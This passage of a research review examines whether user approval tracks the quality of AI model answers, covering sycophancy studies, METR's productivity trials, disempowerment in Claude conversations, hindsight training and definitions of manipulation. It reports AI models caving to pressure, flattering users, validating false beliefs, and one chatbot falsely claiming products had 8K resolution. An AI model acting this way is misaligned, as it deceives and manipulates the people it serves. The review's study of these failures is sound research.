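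In *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, from the University of Florida, Sun explains that people can often recognize excessive flattery but have much more trouble detecting quiet changes of opinion in a neutral tone. The founder of the meal-kit company might distrust an assistant that calls the plan brilliant and then drops its objection to the $20 loss. The same founder might trust an assistant that soberly says, after some pushback, that growth could make up for the loss, even though this answer is just as wrong.

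This difference may explain some of the conflict between studies. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, who if anything disliked the more sycophantic chatbot, may have noticed something that participants in other studies missed. The difference also means a developer can't rely on complaints to find sycophancy. If the developer removes compliments because users object to them, users may trust the remaining agreement more than before.

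A change of position isn't always sycophantic, though. Users would be right to trust an assistant less if it never gave way to a good argument. To show that users trusted the neutral chatbot too much, a researcher would have to compare changes that followed a good argument with those that followed mere insistence.

### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the accuracy and popularity of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no special instructions. The objective version had to put accuracy above agreement and keep its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic version could raise concerns, but only gently and after affirming the user's view. The strongly sycophantic version had to agree with users even when it had reason to think they were wrong.

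Naveed and Fain first ran standard tests with no people involved. They then had 200 people each talk with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Another 198 people each drafted two emails, one complaining about a wrong order and one about noisy neighbors, and revised them after feedback from one version. The assistant wasn't allowed to rewrite the emails. A separate AI model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback.

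| Version | Accuracy on plain questions | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Respect, relative to objective | Satisfaction, relative to objective | Improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | – | – | +0.34 |
| Baseline | 54% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | +0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | +0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | +0.24 |

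The two accuracy columns use different sets of questions, so they can't be compared. Accuracy on the plain questions shows that the instructions hardly affected the model's knowledge. In the other test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, and the versions differed greatly in how often they gave in. The ratings of respect and satisfaction come from the policy discussions and use five-point scales.

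The version most resistant to pressure received the lowest ratings, which critics could cite against relying on user preference. People also trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. A developer choosing among the four versions by satisfaction would have rejected the only one that kept its accuracy above 80%.

A defender of user preference as evidence of quality can cite the same study. Neither sycophantic version received significantly higher ratings than the baseline. Graders found the emails about equally good whichever version people had used, so users who preferred a version other than the objective one did not end up with detectably worse emails. People also rated the objective version while discussing questions that have no correct answer, where its resistance to factual errors was of little use.

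Both readings have weaknesses. The baseline was already sycophantic, which left little room for the other two versions to flatter more. When a user said they liked a piece of work, the baseline became more positive about it in 95% of comparisons, slightly more often than the strongly sycophantic version did. The baseline's average satisfaction rating was already 4.41 out of 5, so the other versions couldn't have scored much higher.

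The similar grades for the emails are also weak evidence that the versions were equally useful. The average email improved by 0.30 points, and the objective version's true advantage over the baseline could have been as large as 0.18 points, more than half of that improvement. Complaining about the wrong headphones is a fairly easy writing task, so good criticism had less chance to help.

The low ratings don't show that people disliked accuracy, either. The objective version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise, push back directly, and point out flaws that nobody had asked about, so people who called it less respectful may have been describing its manner correctly. It also seems to have unsettled participants more often, since they became less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with it and 3.6% of discussions with the baseline. Losing some confidence about a contested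 policy is unpleasant, even though it may be a good result. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of disagreement and tone.

### Programmers who felt faster

People can overrate an AI tool even when it doesn't flatter them. From February to June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects (METR, 2026). METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). According to a later METR report (2026), the programmers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, which means they thought it had saved them about 20% of their time.

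These experts knew their projects well and had finished the work, so they met most of the usual conditions for being good judges. But they did each task only once, so a programmer who finished in two hours with AI had to guess how long the same task would have taken without it. Buyers of credence goods have a similar problem, except that here a randomized trial could measure the difference.

The slowdown is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger, because AI enthusiasts were avoiding the trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back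 some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off.

This reluctance is strong evidence that programmers prefer working with AI, since they gave up paid work on projects of their own choosing rather than work without it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests that AI saves effort as well as time. A programmer who works 10% longer but finishes less tired may reasonably prefer to use AI, just as someone may reasonably prefer a sympathetic chatbot. But that programmer would be wrong to report the saved effort as saved time.

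Programmers may also know where AI helps even if they misjudge how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked separately at tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. AI sped up those tasks by an estimated 12%, compared with 6% for all tasks. The data are noisy, but if the difference is real, the programmers' predictions contained useful information. A manager could use such predictions to decide which tasks to give to AI first, while ignoring the programmers' estimates of the total saving.

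People have since reported larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Respondents' median estimates of the gain in the value of their work, which is harder to inflate with many quick but unimportant tasks, were between 1.4 and 2 times. Tools had improved greatly by then, so these answers could be roughly right. But the median respondent also remembered a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, when METR's own trial, with different people, was finding a slowdown.

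METR looked more closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have learned from the earlier trial to distrust the feeling of working faster, or they may have overcorrected, but the survey doesn't show which.

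### Which ratings match results

Across these experiments, people seem to judge their own experience of an assistant fairly well. Their reports of feeling understood, or of finding an assistant blunt, generally matched how the researchers had designed it. Developers can trust these ratings as evidence about tone, warmth and ease of use.

Ratings were less reliable when the right judgment depended on something the user hadn't seen. Programmers didn't see how long a task would have taken without AI. People who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot in the *Science* paper's live chats didn't hear the other side, and fewer than 10% of the chatbot's replies asked them to consider it. They couldn't tell that the other person's perspective was missing unless they thought of it themselves. So developers shouldn't treat satisfaction as evidence that an assistant saved time, judged a conflict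 fairly or was impartial.

Evidence is missing for factual accuracy and writing. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on test questions, satisfaction in policy discussions and quality in emails, so their results don't show whether the people most satisfied with the feedback also wrote the best emails. Answering that would require ratings and results from the same people on the same task.

Votes between two answers might do better than ratings because each answer can reveal what the other left out. A founder who reads criticism alongside praise can see the $20 loss mentioned instead of having to think of it unaided. Most of these experiments gave each person only one version of an assistant, so their results apply more directly to thumbs-up ratings and satisfaction surveys than to votes. The experiment in which 500 people tried three chatbots is an exception, but participants were asked which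 one they wanted to keep talking to, not which gave the best advice.

The experiments share other limits. Nearly all the participants in the chatbot studies were Americans recruited online, and most measures record what people said they would do. Researchers also used written instructions to make the assistants sycophantic, whereas a model trained on votes may learn habits that users find harder to notice.

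The most serious problem is that the more accurate or critical answer was usually also less pleasant. Suppose a user gives an answer two points for being encouraging and one point for being correct. This user would choose an encouraging but wrong answer (2 points) over a blunt but correct one (1 point), despite knowing which is correct and caring about it. They would prefer an encouraging, correct answer (3 points) to either. An experiment that offers only the first two answers can't distinguish this user from one who can't recognize a correct answer.

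A better experiment would use four answers to the founder, one for each combination of tone (encouraging or blunt) and accuracy (right or wrong about the $20 loss). If founders shown two encouraging answers, one right and one wrong, usually chose the right one, they could tell which was right. If they chose at random, they couldn't, and someone else would have to check the arithmetic.

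## Whether users still approve after seeing the consequences

A founder who can't spot the $20 loss on the page may still notice it when the advertising bill arrives. Some researchers therefore want to ask users for their ratings later. A rating given right after an answer depends partly on the outcome the user expects, and the answer may have shaped that expectation. In this section, quality means how well people fare after relying on an assistant, judged by aims they already had or by standard measures of well-being.

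Later approval is a better test only if the advice has had time to take effect, the user knows what it led to, and the assistant hasn't changed the standards the user judges it by. For example, a founder is in a good position to judge business advice after six months if they have read the accounts and still want a profitable company, but not if they have seen only a growing list of customers or the assistant has persuaded them that profit never mattered.

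*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that collects later ratings in everyday life. If someone asks a chatbot about a trip, the extension requests a rating straight away and another when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation in the person's email. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 follow-up ratings. Their views changed most on trust and relevance, and most changes in trust were downward. They said they had changed their minds after checking other sources or going back over their options, not just because time had passed.

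Eight people are too few to show how often this happens. The extension may also prompt users too early, since someone who has just booked a hotel doesn't yet know whether it is noisy.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers far more data, though less direct evidence of what happened afterward. It looked through conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant had led people away from the truth or from their own values. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and Mrinank Sharma also led the earlier study of agreement in Anthropic's preference data.

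They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that any of three things is true:

1. The person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate.
2. The person's value judgments aren't authentic to their values.
3. The person's actions don't fit their values.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort their view of reality by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort their value judgment by pressuring them into ranking economic needs above the wildlife they care about. Or it could distort their action by drafting a public comment that doesn't express their position, if they then submitted it.

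None of these conditions is defined by whether the user was pleased, so researchers can compare them with ratings without circular reasoning. But they can rarely tell a person's deeper values from a transcript. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measure disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could disempower the user. A doctor has similar potential because the doctor controls both a patient's treatment and the patient's understanding of it, but whether the patient is harmed depends on what the doctor does.

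The researchers sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as routine coding, and a larger model rated the remaining 110,000 or so from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. The larger model also checked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, which the paper calls actualized disempowerment.

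The researchers compared these patterns with approval using a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The table combines the two samples.

| Distortion | Severe potential, December sample | Signs that it occurred, December sample | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that it occurred |
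|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgment | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, it usually did so by validating what they already believed, and rarely by inventing facts.

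### What regret can detect

People who had acted on Claude's words often noticed something was wrong. Some had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and then told it "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But people who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them, even after ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

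Regret can reveal harms that leave a person's judgment intact, but it misses harms that take away the accurate beliefs they would need to see the mistake. The founder of the meal-kit company might reread an angry AI-drafted email to a supplier, notice that it doesn't sound like how they normally speak, and wish they hadn't sent it. But if the assistant had convinced the founder of a conspiracy theory that competitors were sabotaging the company, they might treat every lost customer as further proof.

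The contrast in ratings is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the researchers' definitions partly produced it. They instructed the classifier to count a distorted value judgment or action only if the user expressed regret or disowned it. Someone who sent an uncharacteristic message and remained happy with it didn't count. For false beliefs, the classifier could also count statements of new conviction, including thanks. Given these rules, low ratings in the first two groups and high ratings in the third are to be expected. The persistence of false beliefs is more informative, because regret also counted as a sign of reality distortion and most of these users showed none. But the researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed regret that came later.

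The finding that users liked conversations with disempowerment potential doesn't have this problem, but it has others. Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may have been for other parts of the exchange. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated answers that left more of the thinking to them. The classifier also made mistakes. In a check on 50 conversations, its severity ratings matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. A one-level error matters when it moves a conversation from "mild" to "moderate". The researchers couldn't check the classifier on value judgments that had actually become distorted, because they found no real cases.

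Timing may also explain part of the difference. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 77% of rated interactions through April 2025 and about 83% after that, while disempowerment potential also became more common, especially after May. If three-quarters of the flagged conversations came from the later period, their thumbs-up rate would be over 81% even if users didn't care about disempowerment, compared with a baseline of 79.8% for the whole period. Timing couldn't explain a large gap, but comparing conversations from the same month would be a fairer test.

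The ratings still support the modest conclusion that users don't generally find these conversations off-putting. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, not only a weakness of short-term ratings.

### Whether a preference model rewards these answers

If users reward disempowering conversations, a model trained on human preferences might reward them too. The researchers tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations ending in a message that invited a disempowering answer, and the researchers kept 360 that were especially likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model chose the one it scored highest.

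Choosing the answer that the preference model scored highest out of 32 hardly changed the share of disempowering answers, compared with choosing one at random. An ideal scorer that always avoided such answers would have reduced the share, so the preference model's scores didn't filter out all the avoidable ones. But the model didn't show the strong preference for them that the thumbs-up ratings might suggest. By the amplification theorem of Shapira and colleagues, training would increase these answers only if they tended to score higher than the alternatives. An unchanged average could still hide opposite effects, such as a 10-point rise on half the prompts and a 10-point fall on the rest.

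One published example also raises doubts about what counts as disempowering. A tired user with a report due hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat, take a short break and work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first 0.838 and the second −0.139, and the researchers labeled the first as supporting disempowerment.

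Many people would prefer the first answer for good reasons. They asked for a decision, little was at stake, and they would soon find out whether lunch had helped. The paper says that deferring to someone is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions against one's values. The researchers also found that their grader sometimes labeled two answers with identical advice differently just because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Some of the apparent preference for disempowerment may therefore be a wish for a straight answer.

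### Wanting to return without benefiting

A user may feel no regret about using an assistant, and even want more of it, without being better off. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this with 2,028 UK adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Each participant talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to create versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, claimed to have personal experiences, and showed interest in the user as a friend would.

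The table shows how the relationship-seeking versions compared with the relationship-avoiding ones. All but the last two rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
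| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

Over time, people grew a little tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more, so a developer who waited a month would have seen a much smaller advantage in engagement for the warm ones. But waiting wouldn't have corrected the measures of attachment. People who used the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship, though their emotional and social health was no better. Their ratings of helpfulness were more accurate, since they never rated the warm versions as more helpful.

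Kirk and colleagues also compared how each person's liking for the AI and sadness at leaving it changed over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants, but 23% became sadder at leaving while liking the AI less, which the researchers consider a possible sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the researchers estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level.

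These results don't show that the warm versions harmed anyone. They also can't show whether talking to an AI is good for people in general, because both groups talked to one. The researchers set the schedule, so the trial measured whether participants wanted to continue, not whether they came back by choice. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something harmless. When participants could spend extra time saying goodbye, 44% did, but on average the warm and cold groups didn't differ significantly.

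Another trial shows why people may misjudge advice even when they know how things turned out. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those given personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 60% of the control group. Well-being had changed by about the same amount in both groups.

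When asked whether the personal advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it answered about 1 point higher on average, on a five-point scale, than people who hadn't. The difference was just as large for advice about hobbies, so these reports alone don't show that the personal advice worked. People inclined to act on advice may simply be people whose lives were about to improve, or who like to give a positive report. The participants also couldn't know how they would have felt if they had talked about a hobby such as gardening instead.

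Because the control group also talked to an AI, the trial shows that personal advice was no better for well-being than a chat about hobbies, not that it was useless. The trial also tested only a single conversation, which is weak evidence about months of use. Participants may also have overstated how closely they followed the advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured donations instead of relying on people's reports. Participants found AI advisers more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than human ones, yet they made similar donations whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. People can approve of an adviser without acting differently, and then the consequences can't be used to judge the quality of its advice.

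Flattery may not be the behavior that matters most later on. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined conversations from a randomized trial of an AI that helped people reflect on their careers. Flattery was not linked to any outcome, but people whom the AI repeatedly pressed to make a decision had more doubts about their careers at the end. The pressure may not have caused the doubts, since an AI might press undecided people more often. Doubt can also be a reasonable result of reflection. But the link makes the pressure worth investigating, and a developer who looked only for flattery would have missed it.

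### Training on hindsight

If later judgments are better evidence than immediate ones, developers could train on them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might remove an incentive to mislead. When a rating depends on what the user expects to happen, the assistant can raise it by making the user too hopeful.

Suppose success is worth 100 points to the founder, failure costs 100, and the plan has a 20% chance of success. The assistant's praise convinces the founder that the chance is 80%:

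value the founder expects = 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60

actual expected value = 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60

An immediate rating reflects the 60, while a rating in hindsight reflects the actual outcome, which is worth −60 on average. The assistant can raise the immediate rating just by changing what the founder believes, but to raise the hindsight rating it has to help the founder make a better decision.

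Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad ones to train a model would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate what would happen after the user made a decision, then collected feedback that took the simulated outcome into account. In their main test, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers who each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. A shopper scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was $800 scored 0.8.

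As a small Llama model was trained on immediate feedback, shoppers' satisfaction rose while their actual scores fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. Under hindsight training, satisfaction and actual scores rose together, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions met the 8K requirement.

The researchers then had 200 people try models trained in these two ways. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and they could return it. All participants then rated the chatbot again.

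| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost no help in telling which chatbot was better. People who were more satisfied at first tended to have made better purchases if they had used the hindsight-trained model, but there was no significant relationship with the other model. Immediate approval can therefore be useful evidence until a developer trains on it, as critics of such training would predict.

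Shopping decisions are unusually easy to judge in hindsight. The researchers told participants what to want, so the chatbot couldn't change their standards, and a single fact settled whether a purchase had been a mistake. Neither condition holds when someone asks whether to leave a partner. *Position* (2026), which argues for training assistants to improve well-being, points out that the important outcomes are delayed and hard to observe, so developers use immediate signals such as engagement instead. If a user is unhappy six months after a hundred conversations, it is hard to tell which answer contributed, if any did.

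Simulation provides quick feedback, but the feedback depends on the simulator's accuracy. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes are tolerable because the assistant's answers can't influence them. That removes the incentive to deceive the person giving feedback, but the assistant could still learn to steer users toward choices the simulator overrates. If the simulator overestimated how well meal-kit companies do, hindsight training would reward an assistant for encouraging people to start one.

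### How much reflection is enough

People who set their own standards for judging an outcome may judge it differently at different times. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person still supports what happened, judged by their preferences at a chosen later time, and acknowledges that the verdict depends on the time chosen. A founder might be glad of the assistant's encouragement in the first month, regret it when the company fails in the sixth, and be glad again three years later because the failure led to a job they love. A developer could pick one date, average over the whole period, or give distant regrets less weight, and these rules could produce different verdicts on the same advice.

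More information and more time don't necessarily remove the problem. The founder might read ten accounts of ruined founders, then ten of founders who succeeded because they ignored sensible advice, and conclude that the risk was worth taking. Reading the same accounts in the opposite order might lead them to conclude that it wasn't. Those facts don't determine which order is correct, so even ideal reflection may have no single outcome.

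Someone who relies on later approval can reply that most decisions don't require ideal reflection. The shoppers in the hindsight experiment lowered their ratings after learning only that the television didn't have the resolution they wanted. Similarly, almost any founder who wants a profit will withdraw their approval once they understand the $20 loss, whatever order they learn the facts in.

A developer could check whether a modest amount of reflection is enough by asking users at different times and presenting the facts in different orders. If the verdict stays the same, disagreement about ideal reflection makes no practical difference. If it changes, as it might when the founder asks whether to leave a secure job for a slightly profitable company, the developer should treat the question as unsettled and not train the assistant to favor either choice. But a stable verdict doesn't show that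 the assistant left the user's judgment intact, because a founder it had convinced of sabotage would still believe that however the question was asked.

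## How to tell a manipulated preference from an ordinary one

A founder may approve for years of an assistant that suggested, and convinced them, that competitors are sabotaging their meal-kit company. Another founder may approve for just as long because the assistant taught them to read a balance sheet. Their ratings look the same, so telling the two cases apart requires examining how the assistant influenced each founder. In this section, quality means how well an answer serves the user's own aims, but it is hard to decide which aims are still the user's own after months with an assistant.

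### What counts as manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation and finds that they draw on four features.

| Feature | What it asks | What someone could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Did changing the person raise the system's reward in training? | The reward, the training data, and how users' reactions feed into them |
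| Intent | Did the system plan how the influence would serve an objective? | Whether the behavior stops when influence no longer pays |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | What users noticed and understood |
| Harm | Is the person worse off than they would otherwise have been? | Outcomes for similar people with and without the system |

Developers can study incentives most directly, because they know how they trained the model. They can, for example, diagram what affects what. If a path runs from the system's answers to its reward through the user's beliefs or preferences, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs or preferences. An assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings has such a path, because its answer affects the founder's confidence, which affects the rating. But the incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the model may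 never learn the manipulation that would be rewarded. A model can also learn manipulative habits that nobody rewarded, by imitating characters from novels in its training data.

Intent is much harder to observe. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior will serve some objective, and they note that researchers don't agree on how to detect this. One approach is to remove the incentive to influence the user. For example, a tester could tell the assistant that nobody will rate the conversation and see whether it stops flattering the founder. If it stops, the flattery probably depended on expecting a rating. If it continues, it may be an unplanned habit left over from training.

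Definitions of manipulation that require intent would clear an assistant that had none. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* instead distinguishes accidental from non-accidental influence, so that one account covers people, groups and AI systems. Flattery that survived training because flattered users gave higher ratings is not accidental, even if nothing inside the model represents the user's vanity. A single flattering sentence that an untrained model produced by chance would be accidental.

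The second line is more useful for judging votes, because a founder's vote is equally poor evidence whether the model planned the flattery or merely acquired it. Intent matters more for predicting the model's later behavior, because a system that plans may find a new tactic when a developer blocks the old one.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Carroll and colleagues also think covertness is probably necessary. They consider an influence that someone knows about to be persuasion if the person meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if not.

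In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) instead side with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who don't require manipulation to be hidden. On this view, a person can fall for manipulation while knowing that it is happening and how it works.

Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with a user to stay whenever they try to log off. The user has read that the company designed it to do this, resents it, and stays anyway. This doesn't seem to be persuasion, because the user doesn't think the plea is a good reason to stay. It doesn't seem to be coercion either, because nothing stops them from closing the app. The example supports Benn and Lazar's view, although someone who thinks manipulation must be covert could say that the user gave in to ordinary temptation.

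Whether manipulation must be hidden matters in practice. If it must, a developer could end it by telling users how the assistant influences them. If not, users' approval may still result from manipulation even when it survives that disclosure. Asking users what they noticed won't establish whether they were manipulated either, since they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say that the system changed them.

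The European Union's AI Act combines several of the four features. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Undeserved praise for a birthday poem would almost certainly fall outside the Act. Praise that led a founder to lose their savings might meet the harm condition, but a regulator would still have to show that it involved a prohibited technique.

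### Judging by the earlier self or the later one

None of these definitions treats every changed preference as manipulation, because teaching and good advice change preferences too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of students' math exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. A founder may come to prefer blunt answers after learning bookkeeping from an assistant, or come to need praise after getting it constantly. Comparing the founder's preferences before and after would show a change in either case.

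Comparing users with people who never had the assistant shows how much the assistant changed its users, but not whether the change was bad. People's views shift without an assistant too, sometimes for the worse. The comparison also depends on what "without the assistant" means, since the founder might otherwise have used a competitor's product, asked a friend, or asked nobody.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose judgment should count when a system can change the person it serves. In their example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. Whenever the system does nothing, Bob returns to his original state. For simplicity, suppose that doing nothing is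 worth 0 to Bob in either state and that the system acts once a day for three days.

| Who judges | Conspiracy theories every day | Nothing every day | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 | Nothing |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | 0 | Conspiracy theories |
| Bob on each day, as he is that day | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 | Conspiracy theories |
| Both the original Bob and the believer, each with a veto | −300 and +300 | 0 and 0 | Nothing |

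Most people would side with the original Bob. But suppose the system offers piano lessons instead, with the same numbers. A pupil who sees no point in the piano rates the first lesson at −100, then acquires a taste for it and rates every later lesson at +100. Here the later self seems the better judge. Any rule that uses only these numbers must treat Bob and the pupil alike, so it will either permit the conspiracy theories or forbid the lessons. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

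Each rule has further problems. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the earlier-self rule requires the system to keep him a believer, and to win him back if he starts to doubt. The rule can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

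The later-self rule gives a system a strong incentive to manipulate people, because it is judged by the preferences they have afterward. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human feedback resembles this rule, since people rate an answer after it may have influenced them. Hindsight training, which Liang and colleagues tested on shoppers, reduces the problem when an assistant misleads people about facts. It wouldn't help if the assistant persuaded shoppers who had wanted an 8K television that resolution didn't matter, because they would be satisfied in hindsight too.

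If Bob judges each day as it comes, the verdict depends on how far ahead the system plans. The conspiracy theories score −100 over one day, break even over two, and come out ahead only over three or more. A developer might therefore limit how far ahead the system plans, but that encourages other kinds of influence. Clickbait raises engagement immediately and reduces trust later, so a system that plans only a short way ahead would use it, while one that plans further might not.

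Carroll and colleagues propose the veto rule themselves. It allows a system to influence a person only if every version of that person it could bring about would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This protects Bob, but it also deprives the pupil of the piano. When the possible versions of a person disagree sharply, doing nothing may be the only option they all accept. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

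### Asking people how they want to change

The numbers don't show whether Bob or the pupil wanted to change. The pupil may have signed up hoping to learn to enjoy playing, whereas Bob had no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Ashton and Franklin therefore propose that systems learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, while one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them.

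People generally welcome preference changes that come from their own efforts to learn, but not those that someone else causes without permission. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system predict how a recommendation would change someone's preferences and ask for consent before making it, much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch. The system could also show people the preferences it has inferred and let them correct any mistakes.

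A founder might tell an assistant at the start, "I want to be more realistic about money, and I don't want to end up needing reassurance." This would permit the bookkeeping lessons and rule out the constant praise, though both would change which answers the founder likes. Stating this wish improves on the rules above, which give the founder no direct way to express it.

However, the proposal leads to a regress:

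1. The founder's liking for praise is legitimate if they approve of having it.
2. The assistant may have produced that approval, so someone has to ask whether the founder approves of how it arose.
3. The assistant may have produced that second approval as well, and so on.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could change people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their preferences) and then change their preferences with apparent permission, but they don't know how easy this would be. Meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. For example, a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. This stability makes the regress to ever-higher preferences less pressing in practice but doesn't end it. A changed meta-preference also doesn't prove manipulation, because a serious illness can legitimately change what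 kind of person someone wants to be.

A developer could stop the regress by recording people's wishes before they use the assistant. But holding the founder to those wishes forever would repeat the earlier-self rule and risk trapping them, while accepting any revision would let in wishes the assistant produced. As a compromise, the developer could accept a revision only if the founder still wants it after a month without the assistant, or after talking it over with an accountant. That would catch some of the wishes the assistant produced, but a founder who believed in sabotage might still believe in it a month later.

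### Five tests

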